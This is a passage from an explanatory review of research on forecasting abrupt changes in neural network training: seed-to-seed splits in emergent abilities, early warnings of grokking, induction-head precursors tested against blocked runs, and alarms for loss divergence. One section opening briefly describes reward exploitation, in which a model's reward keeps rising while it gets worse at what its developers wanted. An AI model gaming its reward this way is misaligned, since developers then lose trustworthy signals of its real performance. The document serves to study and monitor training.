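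The split began abruptly at a certain size, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Below that size, a model's performance on the lengths it had trained on gave no warning. One-layer counting models of every width scored almost perfectly on those lengths, but all of them failed at length 60.

However, the sample size limits how confidently we can call the change abrupt. If 1.5% of runs succeed, a set of 200 runs will contain no successes about one time in twenty. The neighbouring widths were also far apart, since going from one head to two doubles the width.

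Strict scoring does not fully explain the clusters. The main tests gave credit only for an entirely correct answer, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the lowest probability that a model assigned to any correct token in each sequence, and averaged it over the test sequences. The runs still formed two clusters. This measure is continuous but demanding, because a low probability on one correct token gives the whole sequence a low score. The researchers also found clusters in average loss in separate experiments on grammar and multiple-choice questions.

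### How many runs it takes to see a rare success

In a simple model of what the developer would observe as successes become more common, failed runs always score 0.10 and successful runs always score 0.70. If a share q of runs succeeds, the mean accuracy is 0.10 + 0.60q, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.60 times the square root of q(1 − q). The chance that n runs include no success is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the last column gives the smallest n that brings this chance below 5%.

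| Share of runs that succeed | Most common accuracy | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 149 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 29 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2 |

As the success rate rises from 2% to 30%, the standard deviation across runs more than triples, while the typical run doesn't change. The standard deviation rises because the runs divide more evenly between two outcomes. Ecologists look for this kind of rise in variance as a sign of slower recovery, but slower recovery doesn't cause it here.

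A developer who looks at individual scores can easily spot one run at 0.70 among 28 at 0.10 without the standard deviation. The difficulty is having enough runs. If 2% of runs succeed, a set of ten will include no successes about 82% of the time.

### A reversal in which successful runs keep improving

When Zhao and colleagues made the counting networks deeper, the results were much like those for addition. When they kept the depth at four layers and made the networks wider, mean accuracy fell over an intermediate range of widths and then recovered. Wei and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in several tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize.

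The successful runs (those above 50% accuracy) got more accurate as width increased, even while the mean across all runs fell. The mean fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose failed runs score 0.10 at both of two sizes. At the smaller size, 60% of runs succeed, with an average of 0.70. At the larger size, 40% succeed, with an average of 0.75. The means are

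0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.46

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.36

If the success rate had stayed at 60%, the mean would have risen to 0.49. With any success rate below about 55% at the larger size, the mean falls instead.

Separating the success rate from the accuracy of successful runs makes the reversal easier to understand and sometimes easier to work around. At a 40% success rate, a developer who trains four models has an 87% chance of getting at least one good one. But separating them does not predict the reversal. The accuracy of successful runs follows a steady trend, while the success rate falls and then rises, so the developer still has to forecast a quantity that changes direction.

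The spread between runs would help little here. In the invented example, the standard deviation between runs rises only from 0.29 to 0.32 while the mean drops by ten points, because the spread changes slowly when about half the runs succeed. An earlier sign is possible if nearly all runs succeed before the decline begins. The first failures would then be rare, and the developer would need as many runs to find one as to find an equally rare success.

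It is also hard to predict which measure of size will affect the success rate. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) reported that depth changes the chance of success, while width improves the average performance of successful models. In the counting experiment, width did both.

### Attention patterns as the reason for luck

The counting and addition models learned one task each. To see whether chance matters as much in models trained on ordinary text, researchers need repeated training runs for a whole family of language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs to the original at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. This gives ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints.

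Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these runs to study when simple abilities appear. In their copying test, the prompt gives a string of numbers, then repeats it without its last token. A model succeeds if it ranks the missing token as most likely to come next. Some runs at the smaller sizes never succeeded, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size did. Larger models tended to succeed earlier in training, although the timing varied a lot between seeds.

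A model can only pass or fail a test with one prompt, so these results would fall into two clusters even if the underlying ability varied smoothly. The probability of the correct token gives better evidence of a sudden change. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, reports that in one 410-million-parameter run this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6. The success counts also depend on the prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the ten 410-million-parameter models, only seven models solved all of them.

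To find the cause, the researchers compared the last checkpoint before each success with the first one after it. For each attention head, they imposed the later checkpoint's attention pattern on the earlier checkpoint and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Imposing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to find the matching place in the first copy. The method gave similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

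This is good evidence that learning where to look was the bottleneck, since the rest of the earlier network could already use the information. It cannot serve as a forecast, because the borrowed patterns come from a checkpoint that had already learned the task.

Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits. Learning stalled for long periods and then advanced in jumps, but nudging the attention heads towards the correct pattern removed almost all of the delay. Adding heads helped more than enlarging them. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares heads to lottery tickets, each with some chance of finding the useful pattern.

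If each attention head independently has a 1% chance of learning the pattern, at least one head will learn it in about 8% of networks with 8 heads, 28% of those with 32 and 72% of those with 128. The share of networks with the pattern then rises smoothly with size, although each network either has it or doesn't. Zhao and colleagues observed the same thing on an addition task.

The lottery does not explain why wider counting networks succeeded less often over part of the range. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to competition between solutions. Extra heads might also give a network more chances to find a wrong solution, but neither group tested this. Baherwani and colleagues say their Pythia results cover only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

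### Whether a split is a usable warning

A split between seeds resembles flickering, in which a lake switches to a second state and back before shifting to it permanently. In both cases, the second state appears while the first is still more common. But each trained model keeps the outcome it reached, so the developer has to count runs instead of watching one system over time.

Like flickering, a split is in one sense a late warning, because some models have already changed. This can help a developer. If one small replicate in 30 has an unexpected ability, the developer can examine that model to find out whether the ability is dangerous before training larger models, most of which may have it.

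A split between runs of the same size is less helpful for predicting the direction of change. It shows that both outcomes are possible at that size, but the more common outcome may become more or less common as size grows, and the split may never disappear. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 replicates per configuration to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Some models instead learned to move the first auxiliary verb. The training questions fitted both rules, and other sentences in the training data favoured one or the other.

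Most three-layer runs scored around 70% on questions that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer runs scored 100%, but some scored zero. A developer who trained one model at each depth could therefore see either a rise from around 70% to 100% or a fall to zero. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when the other sentences were changed to favour the correct one as much as possible, so the split was not a sign that the runs would soon agree.

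False alarms can also come from the training recipe. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) examined an older language model whose fine-tuning runs sometimes failed. The failed runs had settled in a separate region of poor solutions, and the study linked this to vanishing gradients, which make weight updates too small for useful learning. Those runs would form a second cluster in a histogram even though no change with scale was coming. Something similar may happen in ordinary training. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs with unusual accuracy among the fifty, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A developer who sees a split should therefore check whether training was unstable in the failed runs or whether they also did badly on unrelated tasks.

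Zhao and colleagues chose tasks already known for breakthroughs or for large differences between seeds, so their experiments cannot provide a false-alarm rate. A proper test would also need tasks whose trends stay steady.

Some reversals would also produce no split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. In the runs by van der Wal and colleagues, average accuracy fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every model size except 410 million parameters. Accuracy at each size was generally consistent between seeds, so it seems to have fallen across the whole group of runs, rather than because fewer runs succeeded. This decline happened over training time, but a decline with model size could take the same form.

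Variation between seeds on standard benchmarks differs from study to study. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the initial weights changed.

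Training runs with similar average scores can still split on a single task. The Pythia replicates had similar overall accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three runs are also too few to reliably find a rare outcome. If 10% of runs succeed, a set of three has only about a 27% chance of including a success.

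Compute limits how many runs a developer can add. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model one-tenth the size takes about one-hundredth of the compute. Training 29 replicates at that size would take 29% of the compute of one large run, which might be acceptable for an important decision. At half the size, each replicate takes a quarter of the compute, and 29 of them would take more than seven large runs' worth. Using replicates to detect the split early is therefore practical only if it appears well below the size of the planned model.

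### Cheaper replicates from a trained model

Zhao and colleagues tried a way to produce replicates that takes less computation. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training the whole network on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, varying the share of questions. They repeated this with different random weights to get 80 versions per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model, and tested each version on the MMLU exam benchmark.

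The smaller model's results split into clusters at some mixtures. Loss on the test questions sometimes showed clusters that accuracy did not, for example when questions made up 5% of the mixture. But training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 versions, so a developer who monitored only training loss would not have known that the versions differed.

The larger model's results are less clear. In the original version of the experiment, accuracy improved gradually as the share of questions rose from 0.01% to 0.5%, with no obvious split. Zhao and colleagues speculated that even a few examples could draw out an existing ability to handle multiple-choice questions. In their revised analysis, they report a split in accuracy and several clusters in loss.

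Partly reinitialised models may vary less than models trained from scratch, because they share most of their starting weights. *Chair Segments* (2020) compared pairs of image models by mixing their weights in different proportions. The mixtures worked about as well as the originals when both models were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, but performance quickly got worse when both were trained from scratch, which suggests that those models had reached separate solutions. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) similarly found that image networks are more sensitive to small disturbances when they start from random weights than when they start from pretrained ones. Partly reinitialised models could therefore all inherit the same solution, even where models trained from scratch would reach two different ones.

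The method can also err in the other direction. Some of the split may reflect how hard it is for a trained network to recover from losing its last attention layer, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. The Qwen2.5 models already had the relevant knowledge and mainly had to relearn how to answer in the required format, so their split may be weak evidence of when a model first acquires an ability.

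A developer could test whether reinitialised copies of one model can substitute for models trained from scratch, at a size where it can afford both methods. It would train a few dozen models from scratch, then reinitialise one of them the same number of times. If the two groups had similar success rates on several tasks and at several sizes, the developer would have some reason to rely on reinitialised copies at the next size up.

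## Forecasts from checkpoints within a training run

A developer can use checkpoints to follow a single run as it trains, which takes far less compute than training dozens of replicates. Much of the research on forecasting from checkpoints concerns grokking, because a network's accuracy gives little sign that grokking is about to happen.

### Early predictions of grokking

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for an early sign of grokking in the training loss. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. In one case of grokking, the network memorised its training examples within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 steps to solve new ones. If researchers could tell early which runs would eventually solve new examples, they could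 stop the others and save compute.

For each combination of settings, the team measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. The two patterns looked similar when plotted on a grid of settings. The oscillation measure predicts whether a network will grok, but not when, and the team did not report a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They also noted that a high learning rate can strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking.

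*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) proposed watching for an early peak in synergy, which is information that neurons carry jointly but not separately. Networks with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had this peak and later grokked, while those with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok. The researchers trained only five seeds per setting and said the idea needed testing on more models and with statistical tests.

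### Induction heads and their precursor

Howe forecast a different ability, continuing repeated text, and knew from earlier research which internal structure to watch. Suppose a text mentions "Mira Patel" and later says "Mira" again. A model that can copy will predict "Patel", even if it never saw that name in training. Researchers call the attention heads that do this induction heads. They depend on another head in an earlier layer:

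1. At every position, a previous-token head looks one token back and records what it finds. At "Patel", it records that the token before was "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head searches the earlier positions for a record of "Mira". It finds one at "Patel" and makes that token more likely to come next.

The second step can't work without the first, so the previous-token head is a precursor of copying.

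Howe raised an alarm when an attention head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the previous token. The alarm was meant to forecast a gain of at least two nats in predicting repeated random sequences, at two evaluations in a row. A gain of two nats makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable, on a geometric average.

### Forecasts for thirty seeds

The thirty models had two layers each and learned an artificial language in which the current token determines the probability of each possible next token. Some passages repeated at varying distances, because with a fixed distance a model could have learned to look back a set number of tokens without forming an induction head. Howe found this shortcut in trial runs.

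The precursor alarm had a median lead of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss alarm, even though Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight. Small early improvements in copying had almost no relation to when the ability arrived (rank correlation −0.03).

All thirty runs had the same settings, so a forecast based on settings alone would predict the same step for every run. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In the other half, all 15 events fell inside the range. The range is 300 steps wide, while the thirty events were spread over 1,750, so the alarm provides information about the individual run.

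### Blind tests and the 1.19 rule

Howe then finalised the rule, recorded it in a public repository and tested it on new configurations. Each test also included blocked runs, in which the ability could not form. In the table, t is the step at which the alarm went off.

| What changed | Forecast range | Events in range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
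| Different artificial language | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11t to 1.36t | 5 of 5 | None |

The forecast range changed before the third test because Howe had found settings that broke the first rule, which assumed a fixed gap of 975 steps between alarm and event. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The rule had held in the first two tests only because the changes made in them left the overall speed of learning about the same.

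A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs with different settings and languages, the median alarm came 84% of the way to the event, with a range of 74% to 90%. The event therefore comes at about 1.19 times the alarm time. Howe does not know why, but suspects that other patterns in the text compete with copying for the model's learning.

The third test was easier to pass than the first two. After an alarm at step 5,500, the rule predicts the event at about step 6,545, with a range from 6,105 to 7,480. This 1,375-step range is more than four times as wide as the earlier one. A range that contains only 55% of events would also succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty. The ratios are better evidence, since they fell between 1.16 and 1.23 in every run.

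### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Howe blocked 33 runs, either by removing repetition from the text or by giving the model only one layer, which left no later layer to use the previous-token head's output. The first experiment had 15 blocked runs and no false alarms.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even in the runs without repetition, which would have caused false alarms, but its score never rose above 0.061. In that language, the model needed only the current token for its prediction, so looking back had no benefit.

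Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the previous token also affects what comes next, so a model benefits from a previous-token head even if it never learns to copy. In ten blocked runs in this language, the head formed for this other purpose, and the alarm went off all ten times, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe's solution was to require both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the improvement in copying briefly raised a false alarm in two of the ten trap-language runs that did learn to copy. The combination raised no false alarms in ten blocked runs in each language. It also ranked the ten successful trap-language runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe chose the combination before running the experiment, so it was not fitted to these results. Still, ten runs without a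 false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

The trap language is probably the better guide to real models, because the previous token helps predict the next one in almost any ordinary text. More generally, a structure that one ability needs may form early because it is useful for something else. A developer who treats such a structure as a warning of a dangerous ability would need to know what else the structure is useful for.

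Blocked runs for a large model would also be expensive, since each is a separate training run. Howe still considers a library of them the most practical thing developers could take from the research.

### Forecasters that failed on grokking

Howe adopted many of these precautions after failures in an earlier set of 466 grokking runs. Some networks learned modular arithmetic and others learned to recognise handwritten digits. Howe had altered many of the runs in ways that changed when grokking occurred by up to a factor of 100, for example by holding the overall size of the weights fixed.

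On new seeds, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. It failed when Howe trained it on unaltered runs and tested it on altered ones. The alterations disturbed the same measurements that had kept false alarms down.

A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning on the altered runs, but it was more prone to false alarms. The best compromise combined such a probe with a condition on the size of the weights. Howe took the limits for that condition from earlier research on the mechanism instead of fitting them to the data. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no events.

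A run-by-run check showed that another probe, which had seemed even better, was mostly detecting Howe's intervention. This probe needed no labelled examples and appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs. Because the interventions also changed when networks grokked, a probe that only recognised them could appear to forecast grokking. In a sweep, an indicator could similarly pick up a change in the training recipe that coincided with a change in behaviour.

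Two other results limit how widely a forecaster can be used. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digits, and vice versa. On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%, because the blocked networks showed more apparent progress than the successful networks did before grokking.

### Public models and a lost ability

Howe also checked whether the precursor comes first in models that other people had trained. In the Pythia models, the previous-token score was already 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, while copying was almost absent. Both the induction heads and the copying ability had appeared by the next checkpoint. The first generation of OLMo, another family of open models, had the precursor at 8 billion tokens and passed the threshold for copying by 12 billion. OLMo 2 had the precursor at 1 billion tokens and could copy by 21 billion. The precursor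 came first in all three cases, but the public checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead time precisely.

The smallest Pythia model had partly lost its ability to copy by 67 billion tokens, about 30 times as much training as that ability took to form. Howe's method predicts only when an ability first appears, so it did not forecast this loss. Forecasting the loss would need a different precursor, perhaps a weakening of the previous-token head while copying still works. It would also need control runs in which the ability lasts.

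Howe's results cover one ability, and the main experiments used two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe trained these models on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat the experiments cheaply. Applying the method to a frontier model would be much harder, because researchers don't know the precursors of most abilities that worry developers, and a developer usually trains a frontier model once, with no blocked run for comparison.

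### Spectral diagnostics

Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowing how an ability works. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked how the probabilities that a network gives to correct answers change during training. Their method works as follows:

1. Every two steps, record the log-probability of the correct answer to each of 100 training questions, and summarise these values by 19 percentiles.
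2. Divide the run into windows of 500 steps. In each window, fit a linear rule that predicts the next set of percentiles from the recent ones.
3. Measure how badly the rule reproduces what happened. This error is the residual.

A high residual means the network's answers are changing in a way the simple rule doesn't capture. The researchers tested several alarm rules on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Each alarm rule compares the residual with the run's own baseline.

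| Alarm rule | Hits | False alarms | Informedness | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 times the baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 0.08 | 1,774 |
| Over 10 times, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 0.30 | 1,068 |
| Over 20 times once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 0.15 | – |

They had chosen the middle rule. With so few runs, its median lead could plausibly be anywhere from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, it raised almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs.

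Wang and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93. This looks much better than the results in the table because it comes from ranking whole runs, regardless of when an alarm came. A detector that catches 40% of events at a false-alarm rate of 25%, like the last rule, can't have an area above 0.85.

The false alarms probably came from networks without weight decay. In a related set of runs, the residual peaked highest in these networks, which did not grok within the 6,000 steps allowed. Some such networks generalise after more than 500,000 steps, so a few of these alarms might count as very early hits in a longer experiment. In the runs that did grok with a weight decay of 1, the residual peaked about 1,000 steps after the network had generalised, although it began to rise earlier.

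The researchers recommend the residual only for finding periods of training that need closer examination, and they state that it is not a universal predictor of grokking. When they halved the learning rate in response to an alarm, the networks did not reliably grok sooner, and one run in ten failed.

### The feature-bifurcation signal

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derived a signal from the moment when a network's internal activity becomes spread out enough to divide into groups. A small statistical model, called a probe, watches the activity without affecting the network. It describes the activity as a set of round clusters of equal width. If the clusters are wide compared with the spread of the data, the best fit puts all their centres in the same place. The centres can separate once the precision β, which is 1 divided by the square of the cluster width, exceeds

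β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activity in any direction)

For example, if the largest variance is 4, β_c is 0.25 and the centres separate when the cluster width falls below 2. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, which a developer can compute without knowing the right answers to any task.

Yang tested the ratio on image networks that learn without labels, using one healthy run and four altered ones. Removing a safeguard called sharpening made the ratio depart from the healthy run at epoch 2, eight epochs before the accuracy of the network's groupings did. Final accuracy was about 25%, compared with 55% in the healthy run. Using smaller batches also made the ratio depart at epoch 2, but final accuracy was about 70%. The same signal therefore preceded a worse result than the healthy run's in one case and a better result in the other. The other two altered runs collapsed from the start, which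 left no time for a warning.

Each condition had only one seed, and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results, so the eight-epoch lead might not hold in new runs. The method also compares each run with a healthy one, which a developer training the first model of a new size would not have.

In grokking, every network passed the point β = β_c almost immediately. The table gives averages over three seeds for addition modulo 97.

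| Setting | Step at which β passes β_c | Step at which the network groks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 1, more training examples | 54 | 1,250 |
| Weight decay 1 | 37 | 8,900 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| No weight decay | 36 | Not within 50,000 |

Yang interprets the crossing as the moment when a network becomes able to grok, and says that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether it will grok and roughly when. Most of that predictive power must come from the weight decay, which the researcher sets before training, because the crossing came at nearly the same step in networks that grokked early, late or not at all, and the ratio later climbed highest in those that never grokked.

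Even an alarm that precedes every event is unreliable if it often goes off when no event follows, and a third signal may have this problem. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much a network's weights depend on the order of two training batches. On a task of translating commands into actions, the signal rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that none of them grokked. The false-alarm rate depends on whether the alarm went off in those runs, which is not reported. The alarm requires the signal to rise tenfold and reach a minimum value. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, the curvature that the signal tracks grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked.

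The alarm also gives little indication of when grokking will happen. Two runs at the same learning rate both triggered it at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at 16,000. Xu finds that lead time tracks grokking time very closely (R² = 0.99), but this is nearly automatic, because lead time is grokking time minus alarm time and most of the alarms came early. In Howe's thirty runs, by contrast, runs with later alarms had later events.

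### Precursors compared with slowing down

None of these warning signs relies on rising variance or autocorrelation. Howe's precursor is a component of the ability itself, so researchers can use it whether or not anything slows down, but only if they already understand the ability's mechanism. The classical indicators are appealing because they might work for abilities nobody has thought to study.

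A training run fits the classical theory poorly. The theory assumes a system that stays near a stable state while conditions slowly change, but training keeps moving the weights. The variance of the loss also depends on the learning rate and batch size, which developers often change during a run. Notsawo and colleagues compared the level of a kind of variance between runs in one early period. They did not look for a rise within a run, and their evidence does not show that any stable state was weakening.

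Some theories of grokking involve slowing down. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple classifier in which the overfitting and generalising solutions exchange stability at a critical point. Near that point the loss has almost flat directions, so training can take a very long time to reach the generalising solution. This explains the long delay in some settings, but it does not imply that variance or autocorrelation will rise during the delay.

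*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts the time left before grokking from how far an entropy measure is above a threshold. The fit explains about half of the variation in the time left. Its forecasts first become accurate to within 20% about 12,000 steps ahead on average, but the 95% range for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way. The researchers call the result consistent with critical slowing down because the time left is proportional to the distance raised to the power 1.65. However, under this relation, halving the distance cuts the time left by about two-thirds, so the entropy speeds up as it approaches the threshold. The fit also does not measure recovery from disturbances, which slows down in the classical theory. It includes only networks that grokked, so it can't show how the measure behaves in networks that never grok.

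Wang and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a recovery test. They changed the weights of grokking networks by the same relative amount at different times and measured how far the networks had deviated shortly afterwards. The deviation was about three times as large when the residual was high as when it was low. The test resembles experiments in which biologists disturbed yeast or cyanobacteria, but it measures the size of the deviation, not the recovery time. The comparison used only four runs with a high residual and five with a low one, all from networks that grokked. Networks that never grok may go through equally fragile periods.

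In the language-model experiments, Howe compared the precursor with a threshold on the loss but did not compare it with the loss's variance or autocorrelation. Howe has released the data from those runs, including the blocked ones, so other researchers could calculate both statistics and score them by the same rules.

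## Alarms for training collapse and reward exploitation

In some failed training runs, the loss stops falling, climbs and never recovers. Failures in reinforcement learning can be less visible. Training makes a model's highly scored actions more likely, but the score, or reward, can keep rising while the model gets worse at what its developers wanted. The best-known forecast of failure at a model size that had not yet been trained extended a trend in the internal activity of smaller models. Most other alarms work only within a single run or response.

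### Forecasting a failed run from smaller models

Teams training large models have reported losses that diverged under settings that worked well for smaller models. At a fixed learning rate, loss falls as models grow until one fails to train, which makes this a reversal with model size. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced two such failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

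One of the failures starts in the attention heads. To decide how much to draw on an earlier token, a head computes an attention logit

z = q·k/√d

where q is a list of d numbers describing what the current position needs, and k is a list describing what the earlier token offers. The head then gives each token a weight proportional to exp(z). A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. When logits reach the thousands, a head puts practically all its weight on one token, and training can break down. Researchers had reported the problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues produced it in two language models whose sizes differed by three orders of magnitude, and the known fix, which rescales q and k first, worked in both.

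They then left out the fix and tried to predict the failure:

1. They trained models of several sizes at several learning rates, normally for 100,000 steps.
2. At step 2,000, they recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer. Much earlier values were uninformative, and much later the unstable runs had long since diverged.
3. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve relating this maximum to model size.

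Every run with a maximum logit above 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the next model, with 4.8 billion parameters, would cross that level. When trained, that model diverged with a maximum logit close to the predicted one.

This forecast specified the event and the model size before the run took place, which few of the ecological or climate forecasts did. However, one correct prediction of failure gives no information about false alarms. The threshold also came from runs that had already failed. To test it separately, the researchers forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to different levels. The loss got worse when the logits were around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

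The method worked because a high learning rate let the researchers see the failure in small models and learn which level was dangerous. Caballero and colleagues found that small models can similarly reveal a break whose position depends on a combination of quantities. It is unclear what setting would produce a reversal in a small model like the one in the Prompt Injection task.

Wortsman and colleagues also found a less visible problem in the gradients, the slopes that determine how to adjust each weight. The optimiser divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradient plus a constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸. For a steady gradient of size g, the adjustment is proportional to g/(g + ε). This ratio is 0.91 when g is ten times ε, 0.5 when they are equal and 0.09 when g is a tenth of ε. Gradients shrank as models grew, and at the largest size and learning rate they were about as small as ε.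 Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

Here the formula gives the danger level, so a developer could extend the trend without first seeing a run fail. But the gradients in the largest model had already reached that level, so the experiment did more to confirm the cause of an existing problem than to show that the problem could be predicted.

### Later tests of the threshold

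*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the threshold with 20 seeds per setting, but found that it was about 4,000, not the 10,000 reported earlier. A developer who relied on the 10,000 figure could have missed some failures. The threshold was about the same at every model size tested, which supports using it to judge larger models.

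The threshold applies more to a combination of settings than to a single run. When the maximum logit exceeded 4,000, at least one of the 20 seeds diverged. As an alarm for individual runs, the threshold would have caught every divergence caused by a high learning rate, but it would also have raised some false alarms, because some seeds that exceeded it trained normally.

The alarm would have missed failures with other causes. When Zhang and colleagues added random tokens to the training text, runs began to diverge once the maximum logit passed about 1,800. Lowering the alarm's threshold to that level would probably set it off in healthy runs with high learning rates.

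They also found that deeper models were more sensitive to noisy data. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of its training tokens were noise. A developer who trained it once would have an 85% chance of seeing a normal run, so one success does not show that the settings are safe.

The threshold also depends on numerical precision. In *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025), exploding logits destabilised training mainly in a 16-bit format, and 32-bit training was much more stable. In the 16-bit format, models trained normally on sequences of 512 tokens but diverged on sequences of about 2,000 and 8,000. Wortsman and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens, so a sweep like theirs could miss a failure that appears only with longer sequences.

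Other researchers have used the high-learning-rate method mainly to compare remedies. In *Methods of improving LLM training stability*, Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024) forced an 830-million-parameter model to diverge and found that the outputs of all its linear layers could grow, not only the attention logits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 420 training runs, across five model sizes and seven learning rates, to compare ways to control the other failure Wortsman and colleagues had reproduced, a drift in the model's final outputs. These studies support using small models to study instability, which is a weaker claim than that trends in small models can predict which larger run will fail.

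### Alarms within a run

During large training runs, developers commonly watch the gradient norm, a measure of the overall size of the gradient. It often gives little notice and, like Howe's loss alarm, mostly detects a change that is already happening. In *MSign* (2026), gradient norms rose exponentially, to between 10 and 10 million, immediately before each spike in the loss.

A signal closer to the cause can come much earlier. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines rounding errors in the attention computation. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so their total after n steps is proportional to √n, while biased errors keep pushing the same way, so their total is proportional to n. After 10,000 steps, the biased part has grown 10,000-fold and the random part 100-fold. The recent changes in the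 weights therefore become concentrated in a few directions.

Huang and colleagues deliberately created this fault in a model with 8 billion parameters. In one run, the concentration diverged from its level in a healthy run about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient norm were still falling. As with Howe's precursor for copying, the early signal depended on knowing the mechanism.

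Many internal measures also have no universal safe level. Mixture-of-experts models use a router to send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and some developers monitor how similar the router's weights for different subnetworks become. Huang and colleagues found average similarities ranging from about 0 to 0.5 in open models that work well. A threshold suited to one model could therefore give constant false alarms in another.

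Smaller models can provide a more suitable baseline. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's loss by its final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different model sizes almost coincided if the models matched in training tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule, and how long the optimiser averaged over past updates. In a training run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, departures from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss began to rise.

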